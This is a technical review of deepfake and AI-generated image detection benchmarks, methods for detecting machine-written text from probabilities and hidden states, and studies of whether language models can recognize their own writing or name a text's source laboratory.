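In 2024, anyone who suspected that a clip or picture was fake could submit it to TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit detection service whose first users were journalists and fact-checkers. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from these submissions and from posts that X users had flagged. The test set covers 88 websites and 52 languages. Because people tended to submit what they couldn't judge themselves, both the fakes and the genuine items are probably harder to judge than average.

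Chandra and colleagues ran three open-source detectors for each medium, first as published and then after further training on 60% of the new material. Each AUROC below is the average for the three detectors as published.

| Medium | Amount | AUROC on original tests | AUROC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best accuracy after further training | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 45 hours | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
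| Audio | 56.5 hours | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 1,975 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

The study reports AUROC drops of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video scores it lists imply a drop of about 41%. Either way, the detectors lost nearly all their ability to tell real from fake, since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Trained human analysts disagreed on fewer than 10% of items, so Chandra and colleagues estimate that a good detector should reach at least 90% accuracy.

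The audio results probably overstate the detectors' accuracy. When the labelers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labeled it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Commercial detectors therefore helped determine the labels used to score other commercial detectors.

One of the three image detectors was the linear probe on CLIP that Ojha and colleagues introduced in 2023. It caught 99.9% of the fakes, but it flagged almost everything as fake, and its AUROC was only 0.56. Its accuracy stayed at 63% after further training. The training settings were partly at fault. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, tuned the same approach more carefully and reached 81%, almost matching the best commercial product.

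### Whether newer image encoders closed the gap

AI systems can distinguish AI-generated images from real ones nearly perfectly on many collections from the web. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* trained linear probes using a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on nine sets of images from social media and AI art communities. Average balanced accuracy was 61.3% with OpenCLIP and 94.3% with DINOv3. The best result was 98.5%, with the MoEViE encoder and a probe that started from the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo". Accuracy was 81.4% when the probe started from random numbers and 37.5% when the two phrases were swapped.

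Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose the images for *WildAIGC-Bench* differently and got a very different result. Many earlier collections used images that people had openly shared as AI-generated. Yu and colleagues searched for images that had accompanied news and public claims, and kept those for which a fact-checker, the creator or an original photograph established that AI was involved. Their collection has 600 AI-generated or edited images and 638 photographs.

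Their strongest detector on other benchmarks, a fine-tuned Perception Encoder, averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks, including 91.3% on one drawn from several social platforms. On the new images it scored only 60.6% and flagged 23% of the fakes. A better threshold wouldn't have restored its accuracy, because its AUROC also fell, from 98.6 to 56.6. The other nine specialized image detectors also did worse on the new images than their averages on other benchmarks. None of the ten was a plain linear probe on a frozen encoder, so it is still unknown how well a probe on DINOv3 or MoEViE would do.

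*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that two specialized detectors caught a smaller share of AI-generated images over time. The study used 21,700 images from posts on X that had received Community Notes, which are corrections that users can attach to misleading posts. About half the images were AI-generated, and the rest were real pictures with misleading captions. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of AI-generated images detected fell from 74.7% to 39.3% for RINE and from 70.7% to 41.7% for B-Free, while false alarms stayed roughly level. Software assigned most of the labels, but a manual check confirmed more than 90% of them for AI-generated and miscaptioned images, so labeling errors are unlikely to explain so steep a decline.

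B-Free, which was tested in both studies, flagged 27.8% of the real pictures from X as AI-generated but only 3.1% of the photographs in WildAIGC-Bench. Mislabeled images may explain some of the difference, but 458 of the 638 WildAIGC photographs came from the websites of three broadcasters, and professional news photographs are probably easier to recognize as genuine than the pictures people post on X. Detectors would therefore likely raise more false alarms on a social platform than they did on WildAIGC-Bench.

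### Screenshots, re-uploads and photographs of screens

Damage to the files is one possible reason for the failures. Platforms compress and resize uploads, and *Unleashing the Potential* found sizable losses from blur and compression for some probes. Photographing a picture on a screen adds several kinds of damage at once, which *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* describes as a chain of ordinary changes, such as blur, shifts in color, uneven lighting and sensor noise. On this view, the picture is still AI-generated even though the file came from a camera. If the photograph also shows the room around the screen, it counts as a real scene with a generated part.

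RRDataset, one of the eight earlier benchmarks that Yu and colleagues used, includes images that had passed through real platforms and images recaptured from a screen. B-Free caught 98.5% of the fakes in a collection from X but only 47.9% in RRDataset. Effort, a detector based on CLIP, caught 15.1%. The fine-tuned Perception Encoder caught 82.3% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of photographs.

The same detector caught only 23% of the fakes in WildAIGC-Bench, so re-uploading and recapture can't be the whole explanation. Cropping out whatever surrounded a picture didn't help much either. Yu and colleagues had 126 of the fakes both as original posts and cropped to the picture itself, and cropping raised the number that the Perception Encoder detected from 13 to 18.

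### Edits to part of a picture

A single vector for a whole image is poorly suited to detecting a small edit. If an encoder divides an image into 576 patches and an edit covers six of them, those six contribute about 1% to a plain average. Most detectors instead use a summary vector that the encoder computes, but the encoder was not specifically trained to preserve a slight oddity in one corner of the image.

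Abdullah, Ebert and Wasenmüller (2026), in *TAP into the Patch Tokens*, therefore let the classifier learn which patches to look at. The encoder stays frozen. In simplified form, their tunable attention pooling (TAP) computes

z = Σ a_i f_i, with a_i = exp(q · f_i / √D) / Σ_j exp(q · f_j / √D)

where f_i is the vector of patch i, D is its length and q is a vector learned in training. Patches that match q get large weights a_i, so a few of them can dominate z. The classifier then receives both z, after some further processing, and the usual summary vector.

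TAP was tested on OpenSDI, which contains both wholly generated images and photographs in which a generator had replaced a region. TAP raised accuracy from 89.8% to 93.0% with the largest Perception Encoder, and from 86.2% to 91.7% with a smaller one. These scores pool the two kinds of image, so they don't show how much of the gain came from local edits. TAP made almost no difference on images from Flux, the generator on which detectors did worst.

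TAP also raised accuracy on Chameleon, a set of realistic images from art communities, from 92.1% to 95.6% with the larger encoder. With the smaller encoder, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 83.3%, but the change was largely in the kind of error. The classifier judged nearly 100% of photographs correctly, up from 54%, and caught 61% of fakes, down from 98%. On GenImage, TAP lowered accuracy for both encoders. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that the extra detail let the classifier fit the quirks of the one generator used in training too closely.

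WildAIGC-Bench contains a more direct test of local edits, although Yu and colleagues didn't try TAP on it. The benchmark pairs 20 edited pictures with the original photographs and counts a pair as correct only if a detector flags the edit and accepts the original. The fine-tuned Perception Encoder got none of the 20 right, and it gave the edit the higher score in only nine pairs, about what guessing would produce. The best of 24 systems got eight right. Every system failed on a pair in which someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront and submitted the result as evidence that a fire hazard was gone.

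Video detectors have similar trouble with clips that mix real and fake faces. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, accuracy was 31% lower on these clips, and further training only reduced the gap to about 17%.

### Asking a general-purpose model

Yu and colleagues showed pictures to eight general-purpose models and asked whether each was fake, telling them to count AI edits and enhancements as fake. The models averaged 73.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the ten specialized image detectors.

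| System on WildAIGC-Bench | Fakes caught | Photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Perception Encoder | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

These models ran with step-by-step reasoning limited or off where the software allowed it, so they may be capable of better results. Chrysidis and colleagues also found that general models did better than specialized ones on the images from X, but the most accurate, GPT-5-mini, was right only 69.9% of the time. The general models did worse on newer fakes too. Gemma 3 caught 82% of the fakes from early 2023 and 62% of those from late 2025.

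Part of their advantage comes from knowledge about the world. Kimi-K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire in question. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked right for a real fire. The models also use what surrounds a picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped the 126 posts, the share that GPT-5.6-sol caught fell from 61.9% to 34.1%. Across the eight models, detection fell by 45 percentage points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation (such as a generator's watermark) and text about the claim, but barely changed on the 35 posts where it removed neither.

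A model can use a watermark or recall news coverage to judge a picture, as a careful person would, and that may be enough for a fact-checker. But this gives little evidence of whether the model's representations of the picture itself contain information about its origin. Some of the fakes may also have been in the models' training data, perhaps along with the articles that debunked them.

General models and specialized detectors miss different images. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all ten specialized detectors had missed, and B-Free caught 79 of the 240 that Gemini had missed. But flagging an image whenever either system flags it beat the general model alone in only 35 of 80 pairings, because this also combines their false alarms.

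None of these tests shows a model recognizing its own pictures. Some models can now both generate images and answer questions about them, so a researcher could mix such a model's pictures with other generators' pictures from the same prompts and ask it which ones it had made. No published test of this kind has turned up. The closest is *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026), in which a model describes a picture, generates a new one from its description and then answers a question about the new picture. The question is about what the picture shows, so a model could answer it correctly without recognizing the picture as its own.

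## What hidden states and word probabilities reveal about a text's author

A language model's hidden states, or activations, and its next-token probabilities can each reveal that a machine wrote a text. The probabilities depend heavily on the prompt that produced the text, which a detector rarely has. Hidden states depend on the prompt much less, and *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) uses them to argue that models can recognize their own writing.

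### Perplexity

The usual summary of the probabilities is perplexity. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token, having processed only the ones before it. Take the text "Heavy rain fell sideways", treat each word as one token, and suppose the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. Their logarithms are −2.30, −0.69, −1.61 and −4.61, with an average of −2.30, so the perplexity is e^2.30, or 10. The model did as well as if it had guessed among ten equally likely words each time. If the last word had been "overnight", with a probability of 0.16, the perplexity would have been 5.

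Text generators mostly pick words to which they assign a high probability, so machine text tends to have a lower perplexity than human text. But perplexity also depends on the subject and the type of writing. A standard contract that a lawyer wrote may well have a lower perplexity than a poem by a chatbot, and a user can raise the perplexity of a chatbot's text by asking for an unusual style.

Two well-known detectors deal with this by comparing the text's probability with a baseline. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes many slightly altered versions of a text and measures how much less probable they are than the original. Machine text tends to be near a local peak of probability, where almost any change makes it less probable, while changes to human text can raise or lower its probability. *SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) estimates that DetectGPT takes about 2.8 seconds per text with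 the usual 100 versions, roughly a hundred times as long as computing perplexity once. Binoculars, from 2024, uses two closely related models. It divides the logarithm of the text's perplexity under one model by the average score that the other model's guesses would have received at the same points. If a topic makes every continuation hard to predict, both numbers rise and the ratio changes little.

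### Restoring the missing prompt

A chatbot chooses its words in response to a prompt, so those words are most predictable when the prompt is there. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, put a generic sentence in its place. The sentence addresses the model as an AI assistant and introduces the text as something it wrote in response to a user's request. Their detector, EchoPrompt, then computes

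score = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{t=2…n} [ln p_chat(x_t | c, x_{<t}) − ln p_base(x_t | x_{<t})]

Here n is the number of tokens, c is the added sentence, p_chat is the probability from a post-trained chat model, and p_base is the probability from the same model before post-training. Subtracting the second term keeps phrases that are predictable in anyone's writing from raising the score. If the chat model gives a word a probability of 0.4 and the base model gives it 0.1, that word contributes ln 4, or about 1.39.

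EchoPrompt needs no training, although Bao and colleagues used HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, to choose the wording of the sentence. They tested it with the Llama-3-8B models on three other benchmarks, DetectRL, RealDet and RAID. DetectRL, which is used often in this field, pairs human abstracts, news, stories and reviews with texts by ChatGPT, Claude Instant, Google's PaLM and Llama-2-70B. EchoPrompt's AUROC was 98.8 (out of 100) across DetectRL's four kinds of writing, 92.3 on RealDet and 89.5 on RAID. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 81.9% of machine texts on average. The next best training-free method, which also compares a chat model with its base version, caught 73.1%.

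The added sentence accounts for a good part of this. Without it, AUROC fell by more than 5 points with Llama-3.1-8B and by more than 12 with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Most of the benefit came from the clause about a user's request. Telling Llama only that it was an AI assistant raised AUROC by about 1.5 points.

Bao and colleagues conclude that machine text continues to depend on its prompt. Their evidence is that the sentence raises the probability of machine text more than that of human text, even within a single base model. But a base model has had no training as an assistant, so a simpler explanation is that it may have learned from the web how chatbots write, and the sentence makes that style more probable. Under either explanation the detector responds to assistant prose, which fits its lower score (82.5) on RAID's texts from models without chat training. The detector also does worse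 on short texts, with an average AUROC of 75.8 on texts of up to 40 words and 98.9 on texts of 321 to 360 words.

### Projecting hidden states on a direction

Detectors that use hidden states usually start by averaging them over the text, which gives one vector a_ℓ for each layer ℓ. They then project this average onto a direction v_ℓ that separates human from machine writing, by computing a_ℓ · v_ℓ. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the average is (1, 3) for human texts and (3, 3) for machine texts. The direction from the human average to the machine average is (1, 0). A new text with an average of (2.6, 7) scores 2.6, which is closer to the machine average's score of 3 than to the human average's score of 1. The second number, which might reflect the topic, doesn't affect the score.

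Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RepreGuard*, found such directions using 512 pairs of human and machine texts from DetectRL. They ran the texts through Llama-3.1-8B, which had written none of them, and subtracted each human text's activations from those of its machine counterpart. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then gave one direction per layer. A text's score is the average projection of its activations onto these directions, across tokens and layers. When the training texts came from one generator and the 1,000 test pairs from another, the average AUROC was 93.5. When the detector was trained on three kinds of text and tested on a fourth, such as reviews, the average was 91.6, compared with 88.8 for Binoculars.

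These figures are probably not ordinary AUROCs. Binoculars has no training stage, so its AUROC on one generator's texts should barely change with the training data. But in Chen and colleagues' results, its AUROC on Claude Instant's texts ranges from 57 to 74, depending on which generator supplied the training texts. They may have computed AUROC after applying a threshold chosen on the training texts, which would make it equal to balanced accuracy. Liang and Li (2026), in *Steer-to-Detect*, reran Chen and colleagues' detector on DetectRL and got higher values. After training on ChatGPT's texts, it had an AUROC of 98.3 on Claude Instant's, compared with the 85.0 Chen and colleagues reported. So the direction seems to rank an unfamiliar generator's texts well, but the threshold doesn't transfer to them, as happened with the CLIP detector on commercial image generators.

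Liang and Li also changed the method by adding a vector to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at an intermediate layer while it processes a text. The vector is the same for every text, and the model's own weights stay fixed. They trained the vector on 512 pairs so that, by the last layers, the activations for human and machine texts point in more clearly different directions. The table shows the percentage of machine texts that each detector caught in their tests at a 1% false positive rate. All the trained detectors had learned only from ChatGPT's texts.

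| Detector | ChatGPT | Llama-2-70B | PaLM | Claude Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (no training) | 90.7 | 96.7 | 91.4 | 37.5 |
| RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained as a whole | 98.9 | 63.7 | 45.6 | 76.9 |
| RepreGuard | 99.8 | 99.4 | 81.4 | 78.5 |
| Steer-to-Detect | 100 | 99.9 | 91.9 | 83.0 |

As with images, a network trained in full on one generator's output detected that generator's text well and other generators' text much less well. Both detectors that used a frozen model generalized better. However, all four generators are from 2022 and 2023. When another model had polished the texts, the share that Steer-to-Detect identified fell from 96.7% to 23.6%.

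Liang and Li also prove a limit on false accusations. If a user sets the threshold on n human texts so that a share α of them exceed it, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true false positive rate satisfies

|FPR − α| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) + 1/n

With 1,000 human texts and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.4 percentage points. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate therefore guarantees only that the true rate is below 5.4%. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 19,000 texts. The proof also assumes that later human texts resemble those used to set the threshold, which may not hold for a student with an unusual style.

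### How the direction is found and what it contains

Whether these detectors work at all can depend on the observer, the model that supplies the activations. RepreGuard scored 94.7 with Llama-3.1-8B but 49.7, which is chance, with the older GPT-Neo-2.7B. Steer-to-Detect averaged 99.6 with Llama-3.1-8B and 68.5 with Mistral-7B. Size doesn't explain this, since OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, reached 99.9.

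A model's activations can contain the information needed to detect AI text even when one detector fails with that model. RepreGuard failed with GPT-Neo-2.7B, but Vishnyakov and Gaintseva used the same model and got AUROCs of at least 99.8 on DetectRL when training and test texts were of the same kind. Their detector, SV-Detect, fits a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to the averaged activations at each layer and uses its weights as that layer's direction. It then measures how closely a text's averaged activations align with the direction at each layer, and combines those scores in a second logistic regression. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which may not be the one that separates human from AI text. When Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained on news and tested on reviews, directions from PCA gave an AUROC of 50.8, compared with 95.2 for those from logistic regression.

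Even a well-chosen direction carries over better to some kinds of writing than to others. SV-Detect scored 99.4 on reviews after training on stories, but only 86.8 on stories after training on academic abstracts. In a harder test, SV-Detect was trained on 500 pairs from another benchmark, MIRAGE, each consisting of a human text and a version polished by GPT-3.5. It then averaged 94.3 across 13 DetectRL test sets, compared with 86.3 for Binoculars.

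The same detector was much weaker on RAID. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 71.4% of the texts by chat models but only 10.2% of those by models without chat training. Binoculars caught 86.7% and 58.8%, respectively. When SV-Detect was trained on RAID's own training texts, it caught 99.7% overall, so GPT-Neo's activations do contain signs of both kinds of text, but the direction from MIRAGE mostly captured how chat models write.

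Vishnyakov and Gaintseva checked this for four observers by converting the directions back into words, using the part of the model that normally turns activations into next-token probabilities. The machine side included "endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing" for all four. The human side included "anyway", "basically" and "really", as well as the British spellings "analyse", "organise" and "programme", while the machine side had the American spellings "behaviors" and "color". Some of the human texts are BBC news articles, so the detector may partly be separating British from American spelling. A person who writes formal American English could then look more like a machine than the test results suggest.

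Simple surface features explain much but not all of the detector's performance. A classifier that counted only features like dashes, formal connectives and informal hedges had AUROCs of 88 to 91 on DetectRL and 76 to 82 on MIRAGE. The full detector scored 9 to 12 points higher on DetectRL and 13 to 24 points higher on MIRAGE.

### A model's activations on its own summaries

In these studies, the activations generally came from a model that hadn't written the texts. Ardoin and colleagues instead used activations from the model that wrote the AI summaries they studied. They had Llama-3.1-8B summarize 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences each, in a neutral journalistic tone, and compared the results with human summaries of the same articles. Summaries this short leave little room for style because both versions have to report the same event.

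The researchers ran each summary back through the model and averaged the activations at a middle layer. They then fitted a linear probe to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The method, linear discriminant analysis, sets the probe's weights to

w = C⁻¹ (m_own − m_human)

where m_own and m_human are the average activations for the two groups, and C (the covariance) describes how activations vary within a group. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which summaries by the same author already differ a lot.

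They did this with and without the prompt, which contained the instructions and the article, and repeated the experiment with three other models. The table gives AUROCs for the probe and for the model's own perplexity.

| Model | Probe, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Probe, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 47.9 |
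| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 52.3 |

Perplexity was nearly as good as the probe when the prompt was included. Without the prompt, perplexity was close to chance for the Llama models, but the probe lost at most about one point.

Perplexity measured without the prompt mainly reflects how obscure the story is, because a news summary consists largely of facts that are hard to predict without the article. Suppose a summary begins with "Cardiff". The model might give that word a probability of 0.5 with the article in the prompt and 0.0005 without it. That difference alone raises the perplexity of a 31-token summary by about a quarter. The human summary of the same article probably names Cardiff too, so its perplexity also rises. Obscurity varies far more from article to article than wording does between a person and a model. When the article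 is in the prompt, the facts are easy to predict, so perplexity depends mainly on the wording. The model's own wording then tends to have lower perplexity, because the model chose it using those same probabilities.

Ministral's score of 32.3 is well below chance, which means the human summaries usually had the lower perplexity. Ardoin and colleagues suspect that some of the BBC texts were in Ministral's training data.

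The comparison favors the probe in one respect, because the probe learned from thousands of labeled summaries, while perplexity is a single number that requires no training. Ardoin and colleagues didn't test Binoculars or a classifier trained on individual word probabilities. Their result shows that plain perplexity loses the information about authorship when the prompt is missing, but other uses of the probabilities might recover it. A generic sentence like EchoPrompt's could help, though it can't specify that the story is about Cardiff.

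### Length, topic and paraphrase

Llama-3.1-8B's summaries averaged 31 tokens and the human ones about 26, so the probe could have used length to tell them apart. As a check, Ardoin and colleagues removed all capital letters and punctuation and kept only the 10% of pairs closest in length. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Probes trained on one news section, such as entertainment, had AUROCs above 99 on the others, although these scores seem to come from the version with the prompt.

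The probe worked at almost any depth. Without the prompt, AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was only 1.8 points lower at the first layer, the weakest, than at the best one. Little processing has happened by the first layer, so the average there probably reflects little more than which words the summary contains. Vocabulary alone may therefore account for most of the separation. The controls didn't address vocabulary, or spelling differences between the BBC's writers and the model.

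Ardoin and colleagues also planted a signature in longer texts by adding one of two random vectors to Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it wrote. A small neural network correctly identified the vector from the activations on the finished text 99.1% of the time, and 89.3% of the time after the program DIPPER had paraphrased the text.

All of the paraphrase tests used texts with a planted signature, so they don't show whether the probe would still work on ordinary summaries after paraphrasing. In one test, a detector had to separate signed texts from human ones. Paraphrasing only the signed texts hardly hurt its performance, at least for open-ended writing. The detector did worse when DIPPER had paraphrased the human texts as well, probably because machine paraphrasing leaves marks of machine writing on human text.

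### Own writing or any machine's writing

Ardoin and colleagues call their result self-recognition, but their main experiment, like *AwarenessBench*, compared a model's own text only with human text. The probe may therefore have learned to detect machine writing in general.

In another experiment, they kept each probe and the model that supplied its activations, but tested whether the probe could tell human summaries from those of a model other than the one that supplied its training summaries. In the table, rows show the model that supplied the activations and training summaries, columns show the model that wrote the test summaries, and the numbers are accuracy in percent.

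| Probe for | Ministral-3-8B's text | Llama-3.1-8B's text | Llama-3.2-3B's text | Llama-3.2-1B's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.9 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 93.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.6 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.1 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 97.7 |

The Llama-3.1-8B probe separated Ministral's summaries from the human ones slightly more accurately than it did Llama's own. A probe that detected Llama's own writing specifically would have grouped Ministral's summaries with the human ones. The other two Llama probes gave the same result, so all three had evidently learned something that is at least as strong in Ministral's summaries as in Llama's.

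Ministral's probe was much less accurate on the Llama models' summaries, and Ardoin and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the traces are specific to a model. They may be right, but the result doesn't show that a model has special access to its own writing. Each probe was trained on one model's summaries, so it should fit those best, whichever model supplied the activations. Ministral's summaries were also unusually long, at 44 tokens on average, so its probe may rely on features that the shorter Llama summaries lack.

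The experiment varied who wrote the texts but used the same model to read them all. The detectors described earlier suggest that the reading model doesn't need to have written the text, since Llama-3.1-8B's activations separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones almost perfectly.

A test of self-recognition would need summaries of the same articles by two models, say Llama and Ministral, and two probes to tell the summaries apart. One probe would use Llama's activations and the other would use a third model's. If the probe using Llama's activations were clearly more accurate, that would be evidence that a model processes its own text in a particular way.

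## What models answer when asked who wrote a text

A model's answers don't always reflect the information about authorship in its activations. When researchers asked models from 2024 and 2025 who had written a text, they mostly did little better than chance. The best models of late 2026 nearly always name the right laboratory if it is Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. But they almost never name the exact model if it is recent, even when they wrote the text themselves.

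### Security questions

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) looked for questions that could verify a language model's identity, much as a bank might ask a caller to name their first teacher. One of their concerns was that both sides in a legal dispute might use copies of the same model as their lawyer. A copy that recognized the other could simulate the other's next move or try to work out the other client's secrets.

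In their test, ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, first wrote questions whose answers should help them tell themselves apart from other models. All ten then answered the questions in new conversations that didn't mention the purpose. Finally, each model received a question with two, three or five answers and had to pick its own. The researchers removed answers that named a model or company. They showed the rest in many orders because models often favor the first or last option. Each model made more than 45,000 choices.

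Picking one answer out of five is harder than picking one out of two, so the researchers needed a common scale. They assumed that a model gives each answer a score and picks the highest. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for other models' answers and on X for the model's own. With two answers, this implies

P(picks own answer) = Φ(X / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A model with X = 0 is guessing. One with X = 1 picks its own answer 76% of the time from two and 63% of the time from three, so those two results would show the same ability.

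When asked to pick their own answer from two, some models were right well over half the time, which looked like self-recognition, but others were right well under half the time, which guessing can't explain. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. The models largely agreed on whose answers to claim, and their order of preference resembled public rankings of ability, except for GPT-4.

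The simplest explanation for the strong models' success is that they picked the best answer. Davidson and colleagues tested this by asking models which answer they preferred instead of which one they had written, and the overall pattern stayed the same. It also held when answers were limited to 100 or 250 words. The models' success is therefore weak evidence of self-recognition.

Particular models did exceed 90% accuracy on a few questions. The answers to these questions often had a distinctive opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. No more than five of the ten models exceeded 70% accuracy on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

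### One text at a time

A model that sees only one text can't pick the better of two answers. In October 2025, Bai and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write stories, explanations and opinion essays. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. All ten models then judged who wrote each text.

When the question was whether they had written a text, the models were right 82.1% of the time on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Both figures fall short of the 90% baseline for always answering "no", but the F1 score is more informative than accuracy here. It combines the precision P of a model's claims with their recall R:

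F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that always answers that it wrote the text has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.18. None of the ten models reached an F1 of 0.30, so they recognized their own texts only slightly, if at all.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered "no" to short texts and "yes" to long ones. Some of the denials may reflect caution. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned toward "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues also suggest that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship.

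In the second test, the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, so caution can't explain their results. They were right 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right about all its own texts but wrong about the rest.

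When asked "Who are you?" ten times each, nine of the models named their model family correctly every time, while GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in half its answers. The models were less reliable about their exact names, and GPT-5 once dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet. The reasoning traces suggest that the models judged texts by quality and credited good writing to GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini. They also had mistaken ideas about style. For example, GPT-5 attributed a Gemini text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely X but Y", although Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model.

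Other studies reported more positive results. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models recognize their own text, and a 2025 study reported the same for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but Bai and colleagues consider both results only slightly better than chance. *AwarenessBench*, published in September 2026, tested 18 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 15 abilities, including self-recognition, for which it used a task from an earlier benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 out of 100 on every ability, so it probably beat chance on that task, where guessing between two passages is right half the time. But, as noted earlier, a model can pass that task by recognizing machine prose in general, without recognizing its own.

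### Human or machine prose

By late 2026, the best models could recognize AI-generated prose in general about as well as dedicated detection software. Desai and colleagues gave ten models 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The models received one document at a time, with no web access and no samples for comparison. The researchers asked them to list telling features with quotations, weigh the evidence, and estimate what share of the prose came from AI. They counted an estimate of at least 0.5 as a verdict of "AI".

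Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each caught 97% of the texts that AI had written in full. Carbon wrongly flagged one English human text, the false flag mentioned earlier, for a false positive rate of 0.01%. Pangram flagged none. A difference of one document is too small to rank the two. (One of the study's authors works for Pangram's maker.) Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol caught about 99% of the AI texts, with false positive rates of 0.1%.

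These datasets are public, so the models may have seen some of the documents in training. The evaluation company Vals AI had already published a test with private writing samples in September 2026. According to Desai and colleagues, that test showed that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors. They also tested Opus 5.5 and Sol on 200 stories that appeared after both models' training data ended. On the prose of these stories, Opus 5.5 was 0.5 points less accurate than on the fiction in the main test, and Sol was 1.6 points less accurate. Accuracy would have dropped much more if the models had relied on memorized documents.

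A second check used 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from November 2026, published after the release of every model tested. Nobody could verify who had written them, so the researchers compared the models' answers with Pangram's. The four strongest models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles. But Carbon flagged only 78% of the articles that Pangram labeled AI-written. Either system could be wrong where they disagree, so the news check is weaker evidence than the stories.

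Models could also use dates as a shortcut, because a text from before 2022 is unlikely to come from a chatbot. Opus 5.5 used this argument in 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts. To test how much dates mattered, the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents. For Opus 5.5, Sol and Carbon, no more than four verdicts changed on either the prose or the ideas, about as many as when the researchers ran the same prompt twice. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash depended much more on dates, changing 30 of its verdicts on who had supplied the ideas, almost always from human to AI.

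### Naming the laboratory

Desai and colleagues then asked five models which model had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates. The 2,542 texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces that 34 models from 11 laboratories wrote from the same prompts. The table shows the percentage of texts for which each of the five models answered correctly. The second and third columns split the first by the laboratory whose model wrote the text.

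| Model asked | Right laboratory, all texts | Right laboratory, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Right laboratory, other eight | Right model family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8 | 97.5 | 12.0 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
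| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1 | 28.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

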